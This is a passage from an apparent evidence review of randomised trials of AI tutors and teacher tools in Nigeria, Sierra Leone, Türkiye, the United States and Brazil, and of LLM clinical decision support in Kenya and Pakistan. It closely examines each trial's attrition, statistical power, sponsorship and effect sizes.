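The English result is a better measure of how much English the students learned than the overall figure of 0.31 SD, which also reflects their knowledge of AI. Students who had spent six weeks using a chatbot, including a session on its risks, would be expected to know more about AI than students who had not. The gain on the school exam suggests that students learned more than how to answer the project's questions, because schools set the exam independently of the project and it covered much more than the sessions did.

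The measured gains were probably too small, partly because some teachers let students from the comparison group into the sessions, especially in the first weeks. Many students also had trouble creating accounts at first, and average attendance was 72%.

### Missing students in the Nigerian trial

A more serious problem is that 64% of the students offered the sessions sat the final test (422 of 657), compared with 50% of the comparison group (337 of 671). If different kinds of student dropped out of each group, the two groups may no longer be comparable. The programme would look less effective than it was if only the keenest students in the comparison group came back for the test, and more effective if the sessions mainly encouraged strong students to take it.

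The World Bank team used a method called Lee bounds to work out how much this could matter. The method removes students from the group with better attendance until the same share of each group remains. Here that would mean removing about 22% of the treated students who took the test, or 92 students. Nobody knows which 92 would have stayed away without the programme, so the method considers two extremes:

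- Removing the 92 highest scorers gives the lowest plausible effect.
- Removing the 92 lowest scorers gives the highest.

The true effect should lie between these bounds, apart from chance error, as long as the programme did not discourage anyone from taking the test.

The published bounds, 0.26 to 0.33 SD for the whole test and 0.20 to 0.24 SD for English, look too narrow, so the missing students may matter more than they imply. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% of a group lowers its average by about 0.38 SD, which is more than the measured gain. Bounds that reflected the full difference in attendance would therefore probably include zero. The paper's bounds use information on each student's school, which can narrow them, but probably not by this much. The paper does not report what share of students it removed to calculate them.

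The bounds describe extreme cases, so wide bounds would not mean that the programme failed. The team also tried a less extreme correction, which gives extra weight to students who resemble those who went missing. This lowered the estimated gain in English from 0.24 to 0.19 SD and the estimated gain on the school exam from 0.21 to 0.13 SD. The correction uses only students' sex, school and earlier exam score, so it cannot adjust for differences in motivation.

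### One influential school

The Nigerian result also depends heavily on one large school. Without it, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.32. Leaving out any one of the other eight schools gives a gain between 0.29 and 0.36 SD.

The World Bank team attributes the fall from 0.31 to 0.16 SD to the school's size, since it had about a third of the students. But a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not usually halve it. The two figures imply that the gain at that school was about 0.6 SD, roughly four times the average elsewhere. The school may have run the sessions unusually well, or the students who took its final test may have been unusual. A ministry planning for ordinary schools should probably expect a gain closer to 0.16 than to 0.31 SD.

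*Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) makes the trial's data and code available. Another World Bank team ran the code and reproduced the published numbers, which rules out some calculation errors. However, this was not a new trial, and it does not solve the problem of the missing students.

### Projecting a full year

The World Bank paper estimates that each session attended raised scores by about 0.031 SD. It then projects the gain from a 36-week school year with two sessions a week:

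72 sessions × 0.031 SD = 2.2 SD

With lower attendance, the projection falls to between 1.2 and 1.6 SD. Even 1.2 SD would be more than double 0.45 SD, a level that only a tenth of the estimates collected by Evans and Yuan exceed.

The projection is doubtful for several reasons. The programme had only 12 sessions over six weeks, so the data cannot show what a fiftieth would add. The team found no sign that students learned less in later sessions, but a slowdown could easily begin after week six. The final test also concentrated on the topics of those six weeks. A test of a full year's work would cover many more, so each session would raise the score by less. Finally, part of the gain came from basic facts about AI, which students need to learn only once.

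The World Bank paper cites a small Indian trial in which an after-school programme using older, adaptive software raised mathematics scores by 0.37 SD in four and a half months. If gains grew in proportion to time, 18 months would bring about 1.5 SD. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, later tested the software in a sample more than 20 times larger, as part of the timetable in public schools. After 18 months, students were ahead by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. The comparison shows that projections from a short pilot can be far off, although the later programme also differed in other ways, so it does not establish exactly how gains change over time.

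### Sierra Leone: Gemini in mathematics lessons

The Sierra Leone trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. Half of the 48 grade 7 and 8 classrooms were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. The other half had ordinary lessons throughout.

In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. Teachers wrote the opening prompts.

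Scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the Gemini classrooms than in the comparison group (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). About 93% of the Gemini group and 91% of the comparison group took both tests, so attrition was far lower than in Nigeria.

The estimated gain depends somewhat on the method, because the Gemini classrooms happened to start about 0.17 SD behind the others. The 0.258 SD estimate adjusts for students' starting scores, which is standard practice. Without that adjustment, Google & Fab AI found a gain of 0.216 SD, which was not statistically significant. Comparing how much each group improved gives 0.317 SD. All three estimates are positive, but the evidence for a gain is not strong.

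The trial was also only just large enough to detect the gain it found. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, calculated in advance that it could reliably detect a gain of 0.257 SD or more, and the estimated gain was almost exactly that. With the final margin of error, any estimate below about 0.23 SD would have been statistically insignificant. If the true gain were 0.15 SD, the trial could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it by half or more. A larger trial might therefore find a smaller gain.

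The average also combines very different results from grades 7 and 8. Grade 8 students with Gemini gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 students ended up 0.08 SD behind their comparison group. The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classrooms and may be due to chance. If it is real, the programme did not work for the younger students. Google & Fab AI give these numbers in an appendix rather than with the main results.

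### Google's role in the trial

Google ran this study of its own product with Fab AI, which led the evaluation. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation provided support. The main safeguards were that an outside firm wrote and scored the tests and that the researchers registered their plan before the trial began. They later dropped one planned analysis of separate topics, such as algebra, because the test had too few questions on each.

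The evidence about the quality of the tutoring is less independent, because one of Google's Gemini models classified the conversations to measure how often Gemini asked helpful questions and how often students tried to learn rather than get answers. The researchers also could not check whether students who had better conversations learned more, because students shared devices.

Outside researchers cannot easily check the main result because the trial's data are not available even on request, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics trials. The entry also states that dropout was unrelated to which group students were in, although the trial report found a small but statistically significant difference between groups of about three percentage points.

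### Extra time and gains per hour

| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Tutor | Rori | Copilot | Gemini |
| Time offered | 1 hour a week for about 7 months | 18 hours in 6 weeks | 12 hours in 8 weeks |
| Extra study time | Yes | Yes | Little or none planned |
| Assigned by lottery | 11 schools | 1,328 students | 48 classrooms |
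| Students with a final test score | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Gain | 0.36 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Gain per hour | About 0.012 SD | About 0.017 SD | 0.016 SD |

For Ghana and Sierra Leone, the share with a final score counts only students who took the first test. The gain per hour in Ghana is calculated as if there were a session every week from February to August, so holidays would reduce the hours and raise the figure. The Nigerian figure is the gain in English per session divided by 1.5 hours.

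The gains per hour in Sierra Leone and Nigeria are almost identical, but the Sierra Leone result is more impressive because Gemini was compared with lessons in the same subject. Students there learned 0.016 SD more in an hour with Gemini than in an hour of ordinary mathematics. In Nigeria, students learned 0.017 SD more in an hour with Copilot than in whatever they would otherwise have done after school, which for many was probably not studying English.

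Even in Sierra Leone, some classes may have had extra time. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and some used it for more than 24. The timetable had about 27 hours of mathematics during the trial, so the classes that used Gemini most either replaced nearly all their ordinary lessons with it or held additional sessions.

The World Bank team thinks the extra hours alone could not explain the gain in Nigeria, because research on human tutoring finds little benefit unless groups are very small. The slow pace of learning in ordinary classes supports this view. If a school year with 140 hours of English raises scores by 0.2 SD, another 18 hours at the same rate would add less than 0.03 SD.

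But the after-school sessions also had trained teachers, written guides, few students per adult and topics that matched the final test. A class with all of these and no chatbot might also have taught much more per hour than a normal lesson. The team suggests that future trials include a group with one-to-one teaching and no technology, which would help separate the effect of Copilot from that of extra teaching.

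### Why stronger students gained more

Students who started ahead gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. These are the estimated gains for students who started at different levels:

| Starting level | Nigeria, all questions | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | 0.16 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Average | 0.31 SD | 0.25 SD |
| 1 SD above average | 0.46 SD | 0.45 SD |

Weaker students still seem to have gained something, though very little in Sierra Leone. Richer students also gained more in Nigeria, where the World Bank team heard that many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. The estimated gains there were larger for girls than for boys, although one girls-only school seems to have influenced that result. The Ghana study does not report results by starting level.

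In group discussions, teachers in Sierra Leone offered some explanations. Eleven said that students struggled to read Gemini's messages or write their own. Others said that its answers were too long, or that students did not know how to type or lacked basics such as multiplication tables. One teacher described students calling for help from all sides of the room.

The test results only partly support these explanations. Students with better reading scores at the start did not gain more from Gemini than students with worse ones. This may be because most students read poorly, so the differences between them were small. Teachers also often paired a strong student with a weak one, who could then rely on a partner to read. Prior knowledge of mathematics clearly mattered more, perhaps because Gemini worked on the topic of the day, and a student who cannot multiply will struggle to learn ratios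 even with a chatbot's help.

If so, one remedy is to let weaker students begin with the basics instead of the lesson everyone else is doing. Older adaptive software did this, and J-PAL found that it often helped weaker students most. But a teacher cannot easily lead a class discussion if every pair is working on something different. Five teachers in Sierra Leone already complained that Gemini gave different examples to different pairs.

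Simpler changes, such as shorter answers and a few typing lessons, would help students who are new to computers. Two teachers asked for spoken answers, which would require headphones in a full classroom. One reported that Gemini had explained the laws of indices in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, after a student chose that language. Google & Fab AI acknowledge that better AI models will not close the gap by themselves, and suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills are the main barriers.

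### The model, the teacher and the timetable

None of the three trials compared a programme that used an LLM with a similar programme that did not. Each tested a whole package, and an education ministry might not be able to pay for all of it. In Sierra Leone, for example, the monitor at each school also restored the connection when it failed.

A trial of older software in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, shows how much supervision can matter. All the schools had Khan Academy, a free website with lessons and exercises. Randomly chosen schools also got a staff member whose only job was to make sure students used it. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks. The gain was about 0.02 SD per extra hour of use, at least as much as in the chatbot trials. Both weak and strong students improved.

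This suggests that reserving an hour in the timetable and having someone enforce it may matter more than whether the software includes an LLM. The software may still have mattered, because the staff member's job was to get students to use it.

Novelty is another possible explanation. Teachers in Sierra Leone described students rushing to class, and that excitement might fade, but there was little sign of this during the trial. The average conversation grew from about 10 messages in the second week to about 22 in the eighth, and the total number of messages also rose. Rori's gain came after about seven months, when most of the excitement had presumably worn off. However, all three trials measured results at the end of the programme, so they do not show how long the gains last.

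Teachers may also have put more effort into the classes they knew researchers were watching. In Sierra Leone many teachers taught both Gemini and comparison classes, which removes differences in skill but not in effort. One teacher of a comparison class, however, organised extra lessons so that those students would keep up, which would make Gemini's effect look smaller.

The best evidence about the model itself comes from a trial with 165 students at secondary schools in the United Kingdom. Some students got help from a Google AI tutor supervised by human tutors, and others from human tutors alone. According to Google Cloud, those with the AI tutor did 5.5 percentage points better on new problems. Because both groups had help, this comparison isolates the AI's effect better than the African trials do. But the trial was small, and British students with a human tutor on hand are in a very different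 position from a class in Port Loko.

### Newer trials

By November 2026, Stanford University researchers had counted 52 studies that could test the causal effects of generative AI in schools, up from 20 in March (Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026)). Several trials under way or awaiting publication could answer questions that earlier trials left open.

Google and Fab AI are running their next trials in Lucknow, India, at City Montessori School, a large private network. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes a mathematics trial in 100 classrooms that was due to finish in February 2026. As in Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced about half of the lessons. The school's manager presented insights from the trial at an event in New Delhi, according to City Montessori School's *Prof. Geeta Gandhi Kingdon, Manager,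 CMS, at the AI for Learning Forum*, but the trial's registry entry lists no results.

A larger trial at the same network covers physics and chemistry. Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman, in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, plan to include about 9,000 students in 240 classrooms, enough to detect a gain of about 0.14 SD. They will examine whether weaker students benefit and whether familiarity with technology makes a difference. The trial was still under way in August 2026, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry (2026). It should give a much more precise estimate than the Sierra Leone study did, but for private school students in a large city.

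A trial in Rajasthan is closer to ordinary public school conditions. Teachers in 22 government schools used a custom version of ChatGPT on classroom smartboards to help students revise for exams, while 21 other schools served as the comparison. The AEA RCT Registry lists the trial as completed in March 2026. In the United Kingdom, the tutoring company that ran the earlier trial has begun a second one with 1,525 students in four groups. It will run for 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

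The tutor from the Sierra Leone trial is spreading much faster than evidence about it. Google announced on 3 November 2026 that it was adding Guided Learning worldwide to Google Classroom, its software for schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Ghahramani says Google is also releasing the training materials it used for teachers in Sierra Leone. Schools that want to copy the rest of the programme will have to find their own devices and someone to keep them charged and connected.

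## AI tutors without close supervision, and AI tools for teachers

A student who uses a chatbot on a family phone decides alone when to open it and what to ask, unlike students in the supervised trials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Trials in Türkiye and the United States suggest that many students would use a chatbot poorly on their own. Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot mostly asked it for answers, then did worse in an exam taken without it. American students with an AI tutor that withheld answers seldom wrote to it.

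In both trials, students could use the AI as they liked, but they did so in class with an adult nearby. At home they would probably copy more and practise less.

AI tools for teachers have had mixed results. Software that marked practice essays in Brazil raised scores slightly, but a chatbot for teachers in Türkiye made their students less motivated.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT-4 mathematics chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in autumn 2023. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would usually solve a problem if asked. The other had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

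The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to one of the two chatbots or to a comparison group that had only textbooks and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without help. The exam questions closely resembled the practice problems.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
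| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the chatbot groups are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The confidence interval for the exam loss runs from 3% to 30%, so the chatbot probably did harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

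The hints prevented the harm but brought no measurable benefit. The confidence interval for students who used the hint chatbot excludes exam gains above about 0.08 SD, so they learned roughly as much as they would have with a textbook in the same time.

### Why answers on demand can reduce learning

The ordinary chatbot could have harmed students by misleading them with its mistakes or by letting them copy its answers and miss the practice. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

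Copying fits the data better. The chatbot's faulty reasoning lowered students' scores in practice, but not detectably on the matching exam questions. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though they should be easier to spot, which suggests that few students checked its work. Students' most common message was a request for the answer.

The best models of 2026 rarely get school mathematics wrong. They would mislead fewer students, but they also make copying more rewarding.

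The hint chatbot asked students to show their work before it helped, so they had to attempt the problem. The group using it sent more messages and spent 13% more time chatting than the group using the ordinary chatbot. The hint chatbot both withheld answers and had teachers' solutions and notes, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two features.

Students judged their own learning poorly. Bastani and colleagues found that those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint chatbot thought it had significantly improved their exam performance. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tutor works.

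The school was not typical of schools in poor countries. In the main sample, 77% of students had two parents with college degrees and 62% had private tutors. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to copy, although graded homework does the same. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial provides little evidence about lasting effects.

Other evidence of harm comes from the November 2026 Stanford review of 52 causal studies, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. One study used 3.2 million records from an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on graph problems they could not. On supervised tests, their odds of correctly answering problems of the first type fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. In another study, 85 Brazilian undergraduates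 prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later, but they had also worked for 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, which may explain much of the difference.

But direct answers do not always harm learning. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 199 American college students in which those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. The gains lasted better among those who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had the AI draft the essay, but students chose how to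 use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

An explanation can teach students who want to understand an answer, but those who only want to finish the exercise can copy the answer and ignore the explanation.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is an AI tutor built into Khan Academy's exercises. Like the Turkish hint chatbot, it asks guiding questions and withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had the usual remedial lessons, often with different practice software.

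A study in a rich country is useful here because its students did not face most of the barriers that keep poor people from using AI. The Tennessee students had devices, a connection, a free tutor that worked in English and time set aside to practise. If they still hardly talked to the tutor, cheaper phones and data would not be enough to get students elsewhere to do so. But students with few other sources of help might value a tutor more.

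The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. The implied gain was 0.14 SD for students who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout the second year.

These gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. In Tennessee, each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used the site most efficiently. But the margin of error for the Tennessee estimate runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour, so Khanmigo could have added a benefit that this comparison is too imprecise to detect.

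Khanmigo may have added little because students did not use it often. Records from the second year show that 96% of students wrote to it at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days. The median student also sent no message in 83% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
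| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that the short answers are ambiguous. A student who types "48" may be barely paying attention, or may be answering the tutor's question as intended. Still, students put any mathematical thinking into words in only about one message in seven.

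A companion experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested the AI more directly by giving some students practice software with an AI tutor and others the same software without it. The AI helped students correct their mistakes, but according to Walker and colleagues it also slowed them down, and those with it did no better overall on a later test. The most promising results came from students who had the AI and also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, who did somewhat better on one kind of exercise they had practised.

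### Voluntary use in poorer countries

Comparable data on students in low- and middle-income countries are scarce. In the Uttar Pradesh boarding schools, students used Khan Academy for only seven minutes a week when no staff member was there to make them use it. The consultancy Africa Practice reports that the study chatbot FoondaMate, available on WhatsApp and Messenger, helps more than a million students. That number measures the chatbot's reach, but not how often students use it or how much they learn.

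Students who ignore a tutor may still use AI heavily. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* cites a 2026 survey in which about 92% of university students in Latin America said they used generative AI. University students are richer and better connected than most young people in the region, but the contrast with Tennessee suggests that students take up a chatbot that does their work for them more readily than a tutor that makes them think.

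The best long-run data on voluntary use in a low-income country come from teachers. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed 17 months of messages that 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone sent to theTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot. The median teacher used it on about one day a month and sent three messages. About 70% were active in the first month after training and about 25% in the seventeenth. These figures exclude 60 trained teachers who never used the chatbot after training day.

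Price does not explain the low use. An answer cost about $0.0003 in 2024, including the AI and the mobile data, so three answers a month cost about a tenth of a cent. In one group of teachers, 53% used the chatbot at least once a month on average, while only 25% said they searched the web for teaching help that often. A typical web page used about 3,000 times as much data as a chatbot answer.

### Chatbots for teachers

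Most questions to theTeacher.AI (69%) were about facts or concepts, while 11% were about lesson plans and tests and 2% were about classroom management or professional development. When 25 teachers from around the world rated answers without knowing where they came from, they found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of web pages. Björkegren and colleagues did not measure whether students learned more, and looking up a fact once a month would probably not help a teacher raise test scores much.

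A trial in Türkiye did measure effects on students, and they were mostly bad. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave randomly chosen teachers at a chain of middle and high schools a chatbot to help with teaching, and reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. The trial covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students. FutureEd reports that the chatbot followed the national curriculum and that over ten weeks teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

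Students' motivation fell by 0.11 SD, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. They found the courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average test scores did not change, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers (those whose students had lower marks before the trial).

Teachers accepted most of the chatbot's material with little revision, so Sungu and colleagues suspect it replaced some of the thought teachers would otherwise have put into their lessons. If weaker teachers are worse at spotting and fixing a dull or unsuitable lesson, the problem could be greater where teachers have little training. But a teacher in rural Sierra Leone may have hardly any materials, so a mediocre AI lesson could still be an improvement.

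Tools with a narrower purpose have done better. Walker and colleagues describe an American trial in which software suggested replies to human tutors as they taught. These tutors' students mastered more topics, and students of the weakest tutors gained most. In England, ChatGPT cut science teachers' lesson preparation time by 31%, about 25 minutes a week, with no detected loss of quality.

Developers are adapting teacher chatbots to other poor countries. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Cameroon, and EdTech Hub's *Behind the Screen* covers teams in Rwanda and Pakistan that design WhatsApp tools with teachers.

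### Essay feedback in Brazil

There is stronger evidence for software that marks students' work. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) reports a 2019 trial of Letrus, a program that scores practice essays for Brazil's national university entrance exam. The trial included about 19,000 final-year students in 178 public schools in the state of Espírito Santo.

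A lottery divided the schools into three groups:

- In 55 schools, students wrote five practice essays on the platform. The software immediately gave each essay a score and comments from a bank of standard feedback.
- In another 55, students also received a mark and comments from a paid human grader about three days later.
- The other 68 schools did not have Letrus.

The state supplied laptops to all three groups, so the trial measured the effect of the program and not of the computers.

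J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* reports that essay scores rose by about 0.09 SD, whether or not human graders added comments to the feedback. This gain is much smaller than those in the African tutoring trials, but larger than the median of 0.06 SD that Evans and Yuan found for large trials. Students rated feedback more highly when it included a human grader's comments, but those comments did not raise scores further. The state later bought the version without human graders.

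Letrus seems to have worked by increasing practice and changing what teachers did. Students with the software-only version wrote 1.6 more practice essays than students in the comparison group, who wrote 4.9. Students with either version also discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers, who spent less time looking for spelling mistakes.

The schools were better equipped than average. Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, notes that the state chose schools that seemed ready to adopt online technology. Of these, 93% had broadband, compared with 80% of schools statewide, and only one was rural.

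The 2019 version of Letrus also predated LLM chatbots. A current LLM could comment on a student's argument in much more detail, but it could also write the whole essay, which students could not easily have a machine do in 2019.

### What separates the tools that helped

In these trials, students generally did what adults required of them, and much less of what adults only hoped they would do.

| Tool | What adults required | What they left to choice | Effect on test scores |
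|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, Türkiye | Practice in class | Whether to ask for the answer | −0.19 SD |
| Hint chatbot, Türkiye | Practice in class | Whether to ask for hints | About zero |
| Khanmigo, United States | Practice on Khan Academy | Whether to write to the tutor | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Letrus, Brazil | Five practice essays | How to use the comments | +0.09 SD |
| Teacher chatbot, Türkiye | Nothing specific | Whether and how to use it | About zero |

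Because teachers assigned the Letrus essays, 75–80% of students submitted each one. In Tennessee, students did the required practice but mostly skipped the optional conversation. The gains in both places may have come more from extra or better-organised practice than from anything the AI wrote.

The effects also depended on whose work the AI replaced. Letrus did routine marking, which left teachers more time for individual students. In Türkiye, the ordinary chatbot solved problems that students needed to practise solving themselves, and the chatbot for teachers did some of the planning that may make lessons interesting.

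This pattern rests on a handful of trials that differed in many other ways. In their review, Walker and colleagues cautiously reach a similar conclusion that AI helps more when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, though neither use helps consistently. The studies had conflicting results on whether hints work better than answers and whether delaying help improves learning. Tools built for education did not always work better than general chatbots.

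Judging by the review's summaries, only six of its 52 studies clearly took place in low- or middle-income countries: three in Türkiye, two in Brazil and one in Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone study, the only one in a low-income country, is the trial of teacher-led classes with Gemini. None of the 52 tested children in a low-income country learning alone from a chatbot on a phone, which the strong version of the optimistic case depends on.

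### Replacing supervision with better design

Developers are trying to make tutors harder to ignore. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take part throughout practice, but the change came too late to be tested in the trial. In an American study of 90 programming students, those whose tutor offered help unprompted learned no more than those who had to ask for it, which gives some reason to doubt that the redesign will improve learning.

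The companion experiment in Tennessee suggests that requiring students to do something may work better than inviting them to do it. An app can require several correct answers before a student moves on, even without a teacher present, but a student at home can close the app or get the answers from another chatbot.

Teaching students how to use AI is another option. J-PAL reports that this improved learning among college students in Chile, a high-income country. Sending students messages automatically costs even less. In an online economics course with 28,833 undergraduates in Türkiye, an LLM sent some students personal feedback, encouragement and study advice throughout the semester. Their midterm scores rose modestly and more of them took the final exam, but their scores on it did not significantly improve.

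## AI support for clinicians in primary care

LLMs answer written cases from Kenya better than clinicians do, but there is less evidence that they benefit real patients. In Nairobi, clinicians with AI support wrote better notes and treatment plans, but a randomised trial did not show that their patients did better. In Kano, Nigeria, health workers revised their treatment plans after advice from an LLM, but physicians who examined the same patients saw little improvement.

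All the clinics in these studies already had staff, so the results are relevant to the moderate version of the optimistic case, that AI helps professionals do their jobs better.

### Written cases in Kenya and Pakistan

*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 short descriptions of patients, known as vignettes. Physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians scored lower in nine of eleven areas. These are some of the average ratings:

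| What the physicians rated | Clinicians | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaving out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limited extent of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

An LLM's answer cost less than 2 cents and a clinician's cost $3.35.

Part of the gap between clinicians and LLMs may reflect how much each wrote. A clinician may know that a feverish child needs a malaria test but not write it down, while an LLM usually lists everything. A vignette also supplies facts that a clinician would normally have to find out.

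Doctors in Pakistan did much better on written cases when they could consult an LLM. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 58 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Graders marked their lists of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their next steps.

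Doctors with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors probably rejected or overlooked some good advice. But they did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers ran the trial. In those cases, the AI seems to have missed warning signs or facts about the patient's circumstances.

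An earlier study found almost no benefit from giving doctors an LLM. The study's median scores, as reported in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), were 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. LUMS says that training is essential, and training might explain why the Pakistani doctors gained so much more. However, both groups in Pakistan received the training, so the trial did not test its effect. The Pakistani doctors also scored much lower without AI, which left more room for improvement.

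### How AI Consult works

AI Consult is the most thoroughly studied tool for real consultations. It belongs to Penda Health, a company with 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, and uses an LLM to check the notes that Penda's clinical officers type into an electronic record.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version, from 2024, in which clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The button sent the record to the LLM with one of four instructions, such as a request for several paragraphs of feedback on the whole case, but many clinicians did not press it.

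Penda therefore rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinical officer fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to another part.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It adds a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of when to raise an alert.
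3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer decides what to do. If they change the record, the software checks it again.

The timing of the advice mattered. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to reverse. Penda also had to limit the number of red alerts, because clinicians may start to ignore frequent alerts.

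Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described one success in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

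### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which clinicians had AI.

The main results cover the period from March, after clinicians had used the tool for a month:

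| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published reductions. For example, the tool averted one diagnostic error per 18 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, about 35 in 100 visits without AI had a diagnostic error. About half the visits with AI still had a treatment error.

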